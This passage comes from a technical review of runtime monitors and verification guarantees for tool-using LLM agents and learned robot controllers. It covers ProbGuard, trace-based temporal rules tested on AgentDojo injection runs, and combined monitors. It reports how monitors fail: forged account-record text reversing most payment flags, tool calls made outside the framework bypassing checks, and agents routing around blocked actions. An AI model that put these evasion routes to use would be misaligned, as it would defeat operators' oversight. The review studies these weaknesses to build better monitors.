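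Even when the predicates are right, the software can assign them the wrong values. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used keywords to sort tools into classes such as "moves money" or "deletes data". The results matched a person's labels exactly for 47 of 54 tool names. An early version treated tools for Slack, a messaging service, as signs of approval because their names contained the letters "ack". Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the share of attacks detected on one benchmark from 61.6% to 70.1%.

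Somebody also has to write the formula. Language models can draft one from a plain English description, but the draft is often wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark it cites, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning.

### How ProbGuard estimates the risk

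ProbGuard works in five steps:

1. Engineers record runs of the agent and translate each run into a sequence of abstract states.
2. The software counts the transitions between states and estimates their probabilities. The result is a Markov chain and not an MDP, because the agent's choices are already part of the counts.
3. It checks whether there are enough data for a PAC guarantee, and if not, it asks for more runs.
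4. A model checker computes, for each state, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state from there.
5. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ.

In the household example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 recorded transitions from the state "stove off, in the kitchen", or 16.8%. ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of every transition that engineers consider possible, so that an unseen danger doesn't get a probability of zero. If engineers considered three transitions possible from this state, the estimate for turning on the stove would become 32/187, or 17.1%, and a transition that had never occurred would get 1/187, or 0.5%. With only ten recorded transitions, the unseen one would get 1/13, or 7.7%, and most of the apparent risk could come from imaginary observations.

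Wang, Poskitt and colleagues illustrate the last step with an agent that is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model gives it a 0.86 probability of staying safe, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The difference of −0.04 is not strictly a probability margin, because ProbGuard uses a single estimate instead of the lowest probability that the data allow.

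The PAC guarantee limits the error in that estimate. At an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The range is wide because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over a long run, and the number of observations needed grows with the square of this effect. In the driving tests, the effect was so large that the guarantee required too many runs to be usable, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues dropped the imaginary observations and relied on a weaker guarantee. This one needs 185 to 1,016 runs but treats transitions that never occurred as impossible.

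Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so no guarantee covers the results. The figure of 185 runs is what Hoeffding's inequality gives for estimating one probability from whole runs. By the same formula, 30 runs estimate that probability only to within about 0.25. Even the certified error of 0.1 would be too large for the warehouse robot, whose margin in the main corridor was 0.011. The guarantee also assumes that the current abstract state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which is doubtful for an agent that responds to a long conversation.

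### Driving and household tests

The driving tests used Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor warned of every violation in seven simulated scenarios, which covered collisions and three traffic rules. These results show that the method can work on a complicated system, but they are not evidence about language-model agents.

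| Threshold θ | Shortest warning (s) | Median warning (s) | Longest warning (s) | False alarms in safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 6.22 | 15.84 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 9.33 | 23.02 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 15.84 | 38.66 | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so a monitor that always sounded the alarm would do at least as well. The results at 0.3 are more useful, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. Each check takes about 0.1 seconds, but Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest checking only every 0.5 to 1 seconds, which could be too late in those three cases.

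Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, which warns when predicted robustness falls below a threshold. With ProbGuard at 0.3 and REDriver at its strictest setting, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, warned later in three, and tied in two. They do not report REDriver's false alarms, so the comparison does not show which monitor is better.

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, in a simulated home. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

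| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings gave the best compromise, with about a third as many unsafe runs as before and four-fifths as many completed tasks. But the threshold doesn't limit the actual rate of violations, because the agent can ignore a warning. A threshold of 0.9 nominally allows a 10% risk, yet 14% of runs were still unsafe. Dantas and colleagues cite the same 65.37% reduction to argue that monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety, so their survey is not independent evidence for that result.

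Blocking individual actions can also fail to make whole tasks safe. In a survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The finding comes from one study, and they give seven of the survey's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

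### What the trace has to record

ProbGuard can count only what its traces contain, and the records that researchers use to test agents often omit information needed to check a temporal specification. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from three collections through MonPoly, an existing monitor whose temporal logic can refer to particular people, objects and times. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or operating a device.

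| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (outside text tries to redirect the agent) | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC (harmless-looking steps lead to a harmful one) | 71.8% | none in the collection |
| R-Judge (varied records labelled safe or unsafe) | 23.6% | 16.3% |

These rates are weak evidence about temporal logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs in the test contained a recorded approval, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, as a keyword list would have. On R-Judge, the rules missed most unsafe records because the harm lay in the meaning of the text.

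In AgentDojo the user speaks only once, at the start, and cannot approve anything later, so better logging would not have produced the approvals. In τ-bench, a benchmark where agents must ask before changing a customer's record, the user gives permission before the change in 52.5% of runs. But τ-bench has no attacks, so we cannot use it to measure how many the monitor would catch.

Where the trace did contain useful history, the monitor could distinguish cases that look identical at the last step. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule with one that flags only payees who do not appear in earlier account records. On GPT-4o's runs, detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, but the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, though there were only 25 harmless runs. On 700 harmless runs pooled from many language models, the new rule removed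 75 false alarms.

The history can be unreliable because some of its text comes from outsiders. In a test, text made to look like an account record reversed 94% of the flags on bank transfers. Kekatos and colleagues then accepted a payee only if the name came back from a lookup that the agent had actually made. This stopped every forgery they tried without affecting detection or false alarms. The old and new rules behave identically on ordinary traces, so the difference would not show up in a benchmark without an attacker.

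Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the approval that covers it, the source of the data, and the state before and after. None of the three collections has real timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs for rules such as "with consent given in the last 24 hours". These logs illustrate what the logic can express but do not measure how well it works in practice.

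The general rules flagged 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks before the last harmful call and 17.7% at that call, and they never flagged the rest. Even the early flags left little time to respond, with a median lead of one tool call.

### Combining monitors

A single monitor may not suit every requirement. Ferrando's framework, AgenticRV, sends each monitor only the data it needs and blocks an action if any required monitor rejects it. In the main test, a temporal monitor checked that an agent had a recent approval and backup before it repaired a system, and an ordinary program checked the contents and destination of the agent's reports. The test included six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones.

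| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 |
| Report monitor only | 2 |
| Both | 0 |

No configuration blocked a safe request. However, a script chose all the actions, so the test shows that the monitors work together but doesn't measure how often a language model would make unsafe requests. Ferrando also ran a small language model once in each of four situations, as an illustration.

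The framework has to distinguish what the agent attempts from what actually happens. Suppose the paperwork agent tries to pay an unapproved invoice and the monitor blocks it. A monitor for "the agent never requests an unapproved payment" correctly stays at "false" for the rest of the run, and if the framework blocks every action after a violation, the agent can never pay another invoice. Ferrando's temporal monitor instead checks whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened so far. A separate log records the blocked attempt. The argument that no unsafe action gets through also depends on every tool call passing through the monitor, and a call made outside the framework would bypass it.

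### When predicates are uncertain

Some predicates depend on a judgement, such as whether a document contains confidential data. For these, a classifier gives a probability that the predicate is true. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine several such probabilities without assuming that their errors are independent.

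In their example, an agent removes confidential data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to another company. File A is confidential with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and file B is confidential with probability 0.2. If these are independent, the probability of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the removal might fail only when file A is confidential, which raises the first part from 0.09 to 0.1. These failures might also never coincide with a confidential file B, so the two risks add up without any overlap:

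0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

A monitor that blocks any action with a leak probability of 0.3 or more would allow the action under the independence assumption but block it in the worst case.

An exact search for the worst case must consider every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. The resulting risk estimate can be too high but never too low, provided the input probabilities are correct. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average on two collections of agent runs.

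The evaluation used randomly generated error rates and measured accuracy against the exact worst case, not real leaks. The method blocked every action that the exact calculation would have blocked, as the proof guarantees. The more informative result is that at least 98% of its blocks were also correct by the exact calculation. Sampling under the independence assumption missed 30% to 40% of the necessary blocks on one of the collections.

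These tests excluded runs with more than 12 input facts and rules, but the method works worst on long runs. If an agent combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being confidential, the probability that at least one is confidential is 63% if those chances are independent. In the worst case it is 100%, so the monitor would block the action however careful the agent had been.

### When the agent changes

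ProbGuard does not update its model while the agent runs, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues leave this to future work. Its response times are fast partly because the model is fixed. Computing the risk takes about 430 milliseconds per decision, but the monitor can compute it in advance for every state, which reduces the delay to less than 50 milliseconds for up to 32 states. Every update to the model would require computing these risks again.

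The monitor can also make its own model out of date. ProbGuard learns its model from runs recorded before deployment, but the agent may behave differently once warnings appear in its prompt.

*AgentGuard* (2025) comes closer to the loop that Delgrange proposes. It converts the agent's inputs and outputs into events, uses them to build and update an MDP during operation, and applies probabilistic model checking to that MDP. Its value for continuous assurance depends on how quickly its estimates follow a change in the agent. The 2026 monitors described above provide no evidence on this, since none of them learns while the agent runs.

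As with the warehouse's second shift, adding new observations to a long record of old ones would be a slow way to account for a change. But the operator often knows when the language model changes, and can then set the old counts aside and test the new version before it handles real invoices. The operator would get no such notice of a change in the emails suppliers send.

The monitors of Kekatos and colleagues, Ferrando, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid much of the problem because they do not model the agent's behaviour. They check what the agent has done or is about to do against fixed rules, so a new language model does not invalidate them. But without a model of the agent's behaviour, they cannot estimate how likely it is to break a rule later in the run. The error rates in Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method can still become outdated if the new agent uses the same tools on different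 kinds of files.

With Gross and colleagues' method, the environment's MDP stays valid when the language model changes. The verifier only has to query the new model in every state the new model can reach, which is practical on a 4 × 4 grid.

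## Which guarantees survive when the model is wrong or the world changes?

A learned model is always slightly wrong, so a guarantee is useful only if small errors in the model cause small errors in the margin. This holds over a single crossing, but over a whole task the errors can add up to a wrong verdict.

### How errors grow with the length of the task

Suppose the model's predicted distribution for each step differs from the true one by at most e in total variation, meaning that the predicted probability of any event at that step is wrong by at most e. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how this error grows over multiple steps by measuring the overlap between the predicted and true distributions. The overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of it, so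 the overlap after n steps is at least (1 − e)^n.

Their proof concerns the robot's state after a given number of steps, but the argument also works for whole paths. The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, so the true and predicted distributions over paths of H steps overlap by at least (1 − e)ᴴ. For any event A that depends only on those steps, and for the same policy in both,

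| P(A) − P̂(A) | ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ He

With an error of 0.01 per crossing, the simpler bound, H × e, gives 0.1 over ten crossings, twice the permitted failure probability of 0.05. The exact bound gives 0.096, and some models produce an error this large. For example, if the true collision probability is 0.01 per crossing and the model predicts no collisions, the verifier computes a success probability of 1 instead of 0.904.

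| Steps | Simple bound, He | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.99 |

To stay within the main corridor's margin of 0.011 over ten crossings, the model has to be accurate to about 0.001 per crossing. If the model advances in one-second steps and each crossing takes a minute, ten crossings take 600 steps, so the error per step has to stay below about 0.00002.

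Expected return behaves similarly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no return can exceed 100. For a model error of 0.01 per step, the classical bound, the simulation lemma, allows the predicted return to be wrong by up to 99. Lobel and Parr reduce this to about 50 and prove that no tighter bound is possible without more information. In their example, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of getting stuck in a state that gives no reward.

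*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how models learn, since further analysis can add little. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods look fewer than ten steps ahead in a learned model because errors grow with each step. A verifier cannot limit how far it looks ahead in this way if the specification covers the whole task.

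The case for model-based verification is stronger than total variation bounds suggest, because total variation treats all errors alike and many of them hardly affect safety. Suppose the robot's collision probability is 0.004 per attempt, but the model gives it a 5% chance of turning back at an obstruction when the true chance is 15%. The error is 0.1 per attempt, so the exact bound allows the result to be wrong by 0.65 after ten attempts. Yet the true probability of ten clean crossings is 0.954, only slightly below the 0.959 computed from the model. Robust value iteration on an interval MDP accounts for this by weighing each error by its effect on the probability of satisfying the specification.

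### When one state stands for two situations

A verifier can check a model correctly and still get the wrong answer if the model merges situations that differ in safety. Suppose a robot's model treats two junctions as one state. The collision probability per crossing is 0.002 at the quiet junction and 0.022 at the one forklifts use, and the robot makes 90% of its crossings at the quiet one. The average in the log is 0.004, from which the verifier computes a 0.961 probability of ten crossings without a collision. More data would only narrow the interval around 0.004, which is wrong for both junctions. If a new policy sends the robot through the forklift junction every time, the probability of ten crossings without a collision falls to 0.80.

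Bisimulation defines when merging is harmless. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and if every action leads from both, with equal probability, to each group of bisimilar states. Learned probabilities almost never match exactly, so researchers measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use a distance between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy and discount factor γ, it is

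d(s, t) = 1 if the labels of s and t differ, and γ W(s, t) otherwise

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, calculated with d itself as the distance between states.

For the two junctions, suppose a collision ends the run and the robot returns to the same junction after every clean crossing. The collision probabilities differ by 0.02, and both runs continue with probability 0.978, so

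d = γ (0.02 + 0.978 d)

With γ = 0.99, the distance is about 0.62. It is much larger than 0.02 because the robot faces the same difference again after each clean crossing.

Nobody can calculate these distances directly for an unknown environment with continuous states. The 2021 paper therefore bounds their average using the transition loss L, the average error in the predicted next latent state:

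average distance between a state and its latent state ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

The same expression bounds the average error in the discounted probability of satisfying a formula such as "no collision until done". It equals 99L at γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the probability is the one in the robot's requirement.

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) learned latent models for five standard control tasks and computed the discounted probability of failure in each. The table adds the bound that follows from their measured losses.

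| Task | Transition loss | Error bound, 99L | Failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so these bounds give no information about whether the failure probabilities are right.

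Part of the measured loss may not be model error. The true loss is hard to estimate, so the method uses a larger quantity, 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the next state that actually occurred. Even a perfect model would score 0.5 on a coin toss and about 0.008 on the robot's main corridor, and a loss of 0.008 still gives an error bound of 0.79. Estimating even this substitute precisely enough to add no more than 0.01 to the bound would take about 300 million steps at 99% confidence.

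The 2023 experiments do support the models' practical value. The simplified policies, which act on latent states, matched the originals' performance and sometimes exceeded it. The return in the model differed from the return in the real task by 0.04 to 4.3. But these results concern only reward under one policy, and a model could predict reward well while failing to predict a rare collision.

The theorems also assume that situations with different labels never share a latent state. The 2023 encoder ensures this by copying the labels into the latent state, so it cannot merge a collision with a collision-free crossing. It can still merge a situation one step away from a collision with another that is one step away from safety.

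### Average error hides unvisited places

The transition loss is an average over the states that the current policy visits. If the robot takes the shortcut on one crossing in 10,000, a model that is completely wrong about the shortcut adds only 0.0001 to the average. Under a new policy that always takes the shortcut, the average error would be 1. In general, changing the policy can multiply the average error by as much as the largest ratio of new to old visit frequencies, which here is 10,000.

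The bound for two merged states has the same weakness. It multiplies 99L by 1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t), where ξ is the share of time the agent spends in each state. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is about 11, but if the agent spends only 0.0001 of its time in one state, it is over 10,000.

One defence is to change the policy slowly, as the Deep SPI bound of Delgrange and colleagues requires. Another is to estimate the error separately for each region. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimators are conservative and often static, and proposes certificates that the agent updates as it collects data, with local error estimates that would limit how far ahead it may plan in the model. This would be an improvement, because the shortcut would get its own large error estimate instead of being hidden by a low average error. However, Delgrange's agenda does not provide an algorithm, and any estimate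 for a region without data has to come from an assumption.

### Checking again and again

A policy with a success probability just under 0.95 has about a 1% chance of passing 90 clean runs. If the agent submits 100 such policies and each gets its own 90 runs, at least one passes with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The simplest remedy is to divide the error budget among the tests. To keep the total below 1%, each of the 100 tests gets 0.01%, and the number of clean runs N must satisfy 0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.0001. This requires 180 runs, so a test that is a hundred times stricter needs only twice as many runs. But the stricter test also rejects more good policies. For a policy with a success probability of 0.99, the chance of passing falls from 40% to 16%.

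Engineers who don't know how many updates to expect can again use shares proportional to 1/i², where i is now the update number. The first update then needs 100 clean runs and the hundredth needs 280.

The confidence sequences described earlier solve a different problem, checking one policy many times. The policy must complete 193 clean runs instead of 90, but engineers can look at the results after every run and stop whenever they like.

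Each new policy has its own success probability, so it needs a new test, and the error budget still has to cover all the candidates. Transition probabilities, such as the chance that a worker steps out in a given situation, stay the same when the robot changes its policy. If the confidence sequences for all transitions hold, the worst-case values are therefore valid for all policies at every update. This is a strong argument for checking updates on an interval MDP, but it requires a fixed world and states that don't merge different situations. In the example with two junctions, the collision probability of the merged state depends on how often the policy visits each junction.

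### Policy updates make calibration data outdated

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration trips and the new trip are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten trips in the earlier example is equally likely. If the robot has since learned to pass closer to workers, the forecast errors from its old trips were measured while it drove more cautiously, so the error bound may be too small.

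The monitor can also break exchangeability. If an alarm makes the robot slow down, nobody learns how the trip would have ended at full speed. If engineers then build the next calibration set only from uninterrupted trips, they leave out many of the trips that were hardest to predict.

The agent can calculate the size of a policy update, unlike that of a change in the environment. If the update changes the action probabilities by at most c in total variation at each decision, then by the overlap argument the distribution of trips with H decisions shifts by at most Hc. With 20 decisions and c = 0.002, the shift is at most 0.04. The robust conformal method described earlier can still give a 95% guarantee under a shift of this size with 99 calibration trips.

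A second update of the same size could bring the total shift to 0.08. This exceeds the failure probability of 0.05, so the error bound becomes infinite. The monitor then needs new calibration trips made with the current policy. Even a single update at the Deep SPI limit could be too large, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the limit allows a shift of up to about 0.1 over 20 decisions.

### Sudden change, slow drift and arbitrary change

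After a sudden change, a PAC guarantee becomes valid again once the verifier uses only data collected after the change, which requires knowing when the change happened. The operator knows when the second shift starts, but without such notice the robot has to detect the change from its own data. At the new collision probability of 0.008, it makes 125 crossings on average before its first collision, and a detector that relies on collisions could not give a warning until somebody had been hit. Near misses are more frequent, so a monitor that records robustness could detect the change sooner if the change also affects them.

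Engineers can also prepare for a change by widening the interval for the collision probability to include 0.008. The guarantee then survives the second shift, but the worst-case success probability is 0.923, so the robot fails the requirement from the start. In experiments by Suilen and colleagues, linearly updating intervals adapted to a change, but the set of possible transitions stayed the same throughout. Those results therefore do not cover forklifts appearing in a new corridor.

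A guarantee can hold continuously if the world drifts slowly and engineers know the maximum rate. Suppose the collision probability can rise by at most r per crossing, and the verifier uses the last W crossings, all without a collision. At 99% confidence, the average probability over this period is at most ln(100)/W. The current probability can exceed that average by about rW/2, so

current collision probability ≤ ln(100)/W + rW/2

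A longer window reduces the first term but increases the second. Without drift, the bound reaches the required 0.0051 after about 900 clean crossings. If r is one in a million, it takes about 1,000.

Choosing W to minimise the bound gives √(2r ln 100). If the collision probability can rise by more than about 0.0028 per 1,000 crossings, this minimum is above 0.0051, and no clean record is long enough to certify the robot. At that rate, the probability could double from 0.004 to 0.008 in about 1,400 crossings. An engineer might know how fast brake wear can raise the probability, but a limit for changes in warehouse traffic would be much harder to justify.

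If the world can change arbitrarily, past data cannot guarantee the next crossing, because the change may happen just before it. Guarantees are still possible for long-run averages, such as the miss rate in adaptive conformal prediction.

### Failures that no margin detects

The margin compares a model with a specification, so it can remain large despite an error in the specification, the sensors or the set of states.

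If the specification forbids only collisions, a robot can block a fire exit without reducing its margin. Delgrange suggests that a language model could revise specifications when circumstances change, such as when a corridor is blocked, and that a verifier could check the result. The verifier can find contradictions between a program and the specification, but it cannot determine whether the specification covers everything the warehouse's managers care about.

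Faulty sensing affects both kinds of margin. If a sensor reports every distance as 0.3 m too long, a robot that passes 0.4 m from a worker records 0.7 m and a robustness of 0.2 m, although the true robustness is −0.1 m. If a contact sensor misses half of all collisions, a true collision probability of 0.008 is estimated from the log as 0.004. The computed probability margin is then 0.011, although the true margin is −0.027. Data from more crossings reduces the estimate's statistical uncertainty but does not correct this error.

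Missing states, such as the forklifts on the shortcut, leave the margin unchanged too.

Defenders of these methods can reply that no single component should have to solve all of these problems. Lin and colleagues explicitly assume a fixed safety requirement and error-free knowledge of the map, the system's state and the obstacles, to separate monitoring from perception. That is a reasonable way to divide the research, but an operator still has to add up the risks from each component. If perception fails on 1% of trips and the monitor's bound fails on 5%, the combined guarantee covers only 94% of trips.

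A system can remain safe even after a broken assumption removes its guarantee, as in Lin and colleagues' balancing task, but knowing this doesn't help decide which surprises are dangerous.

The most convincing reply is that engineers can test explicit assumptions. They can compare the collision log with injury reports, measure distances with a second sensor, and check forecasts against outcomes. They can also withdraw a certificate as soon as the robot observes a transition that is impossible under the model. These checks catch many errors early, but on the shortcut, the first such transition could be a collision with a forklift.

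### Guarantees and their assumptions

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of a recorded trip | Any trip that differs by less than the margin also satisfies the formula | Predicates measure true distances; readings are frequent enough | Sensor errors larger than the margin; events between readings |
| Interval MDP with PAC intervals | At the stated confidence, the policy succeeds at least as often as in the worst case | Fixed probabilities; correct states and transitions; one planned check | A changed world; merged or missing states; repeated checks |
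| Interval MDP with confidence sequences | The same, for every policy and at every update | Fixed probabilities; correct states and transitions | A changed world; merged or missing states |
| Linearly updating intervals | Convergence to the true probabilities with unlimited data | A fixed world; no cap on prior strength | No guarantee for finite data; adapts to change only in experiments |
| Latent-model bounds | A limit on the average error under one policy | Correct labels; data from that policy | A new policy; rare states; bounds above 1 |
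| Split conformal prediction | The error bound holds on at least the chosen share of trips, on average | Exchangeable trips | A policy update; a changed world |
| Robust conformal prediction | The same, after a limited shift | A known limit on the shift, smaller than the failure probability | A larger shift, including one built up over several updates |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The long-run miss rate approaches its target | The monitor observes the outcome of every forecast | Works under any change, but misses can cluster at dangerous moments |
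| Violation-budget shield | Every policy that obeys the shield meets the requirement | Intervals contain the true probabilities; the safest policy passes | Whatever invalidates the intervals |
| Discarding contradicted models | Every state the agent reaches is safe | One candidate model is accurate and stays accurate | No accurate candidate; a change after the agent has discarded the right model |
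| Safe policy improvement | The new policy is no worse than the old one, up to a stated error | Enough data or small model losses; limited policy changes | Large updates; error terms bigger than any possible return |
| 90 fresh trials | With 99% confidence, at least 95% of runs do as well as the worst trial | A frozen policy; independent trials that resemble actual use | Policy updates; a changed world; repeated submissions |
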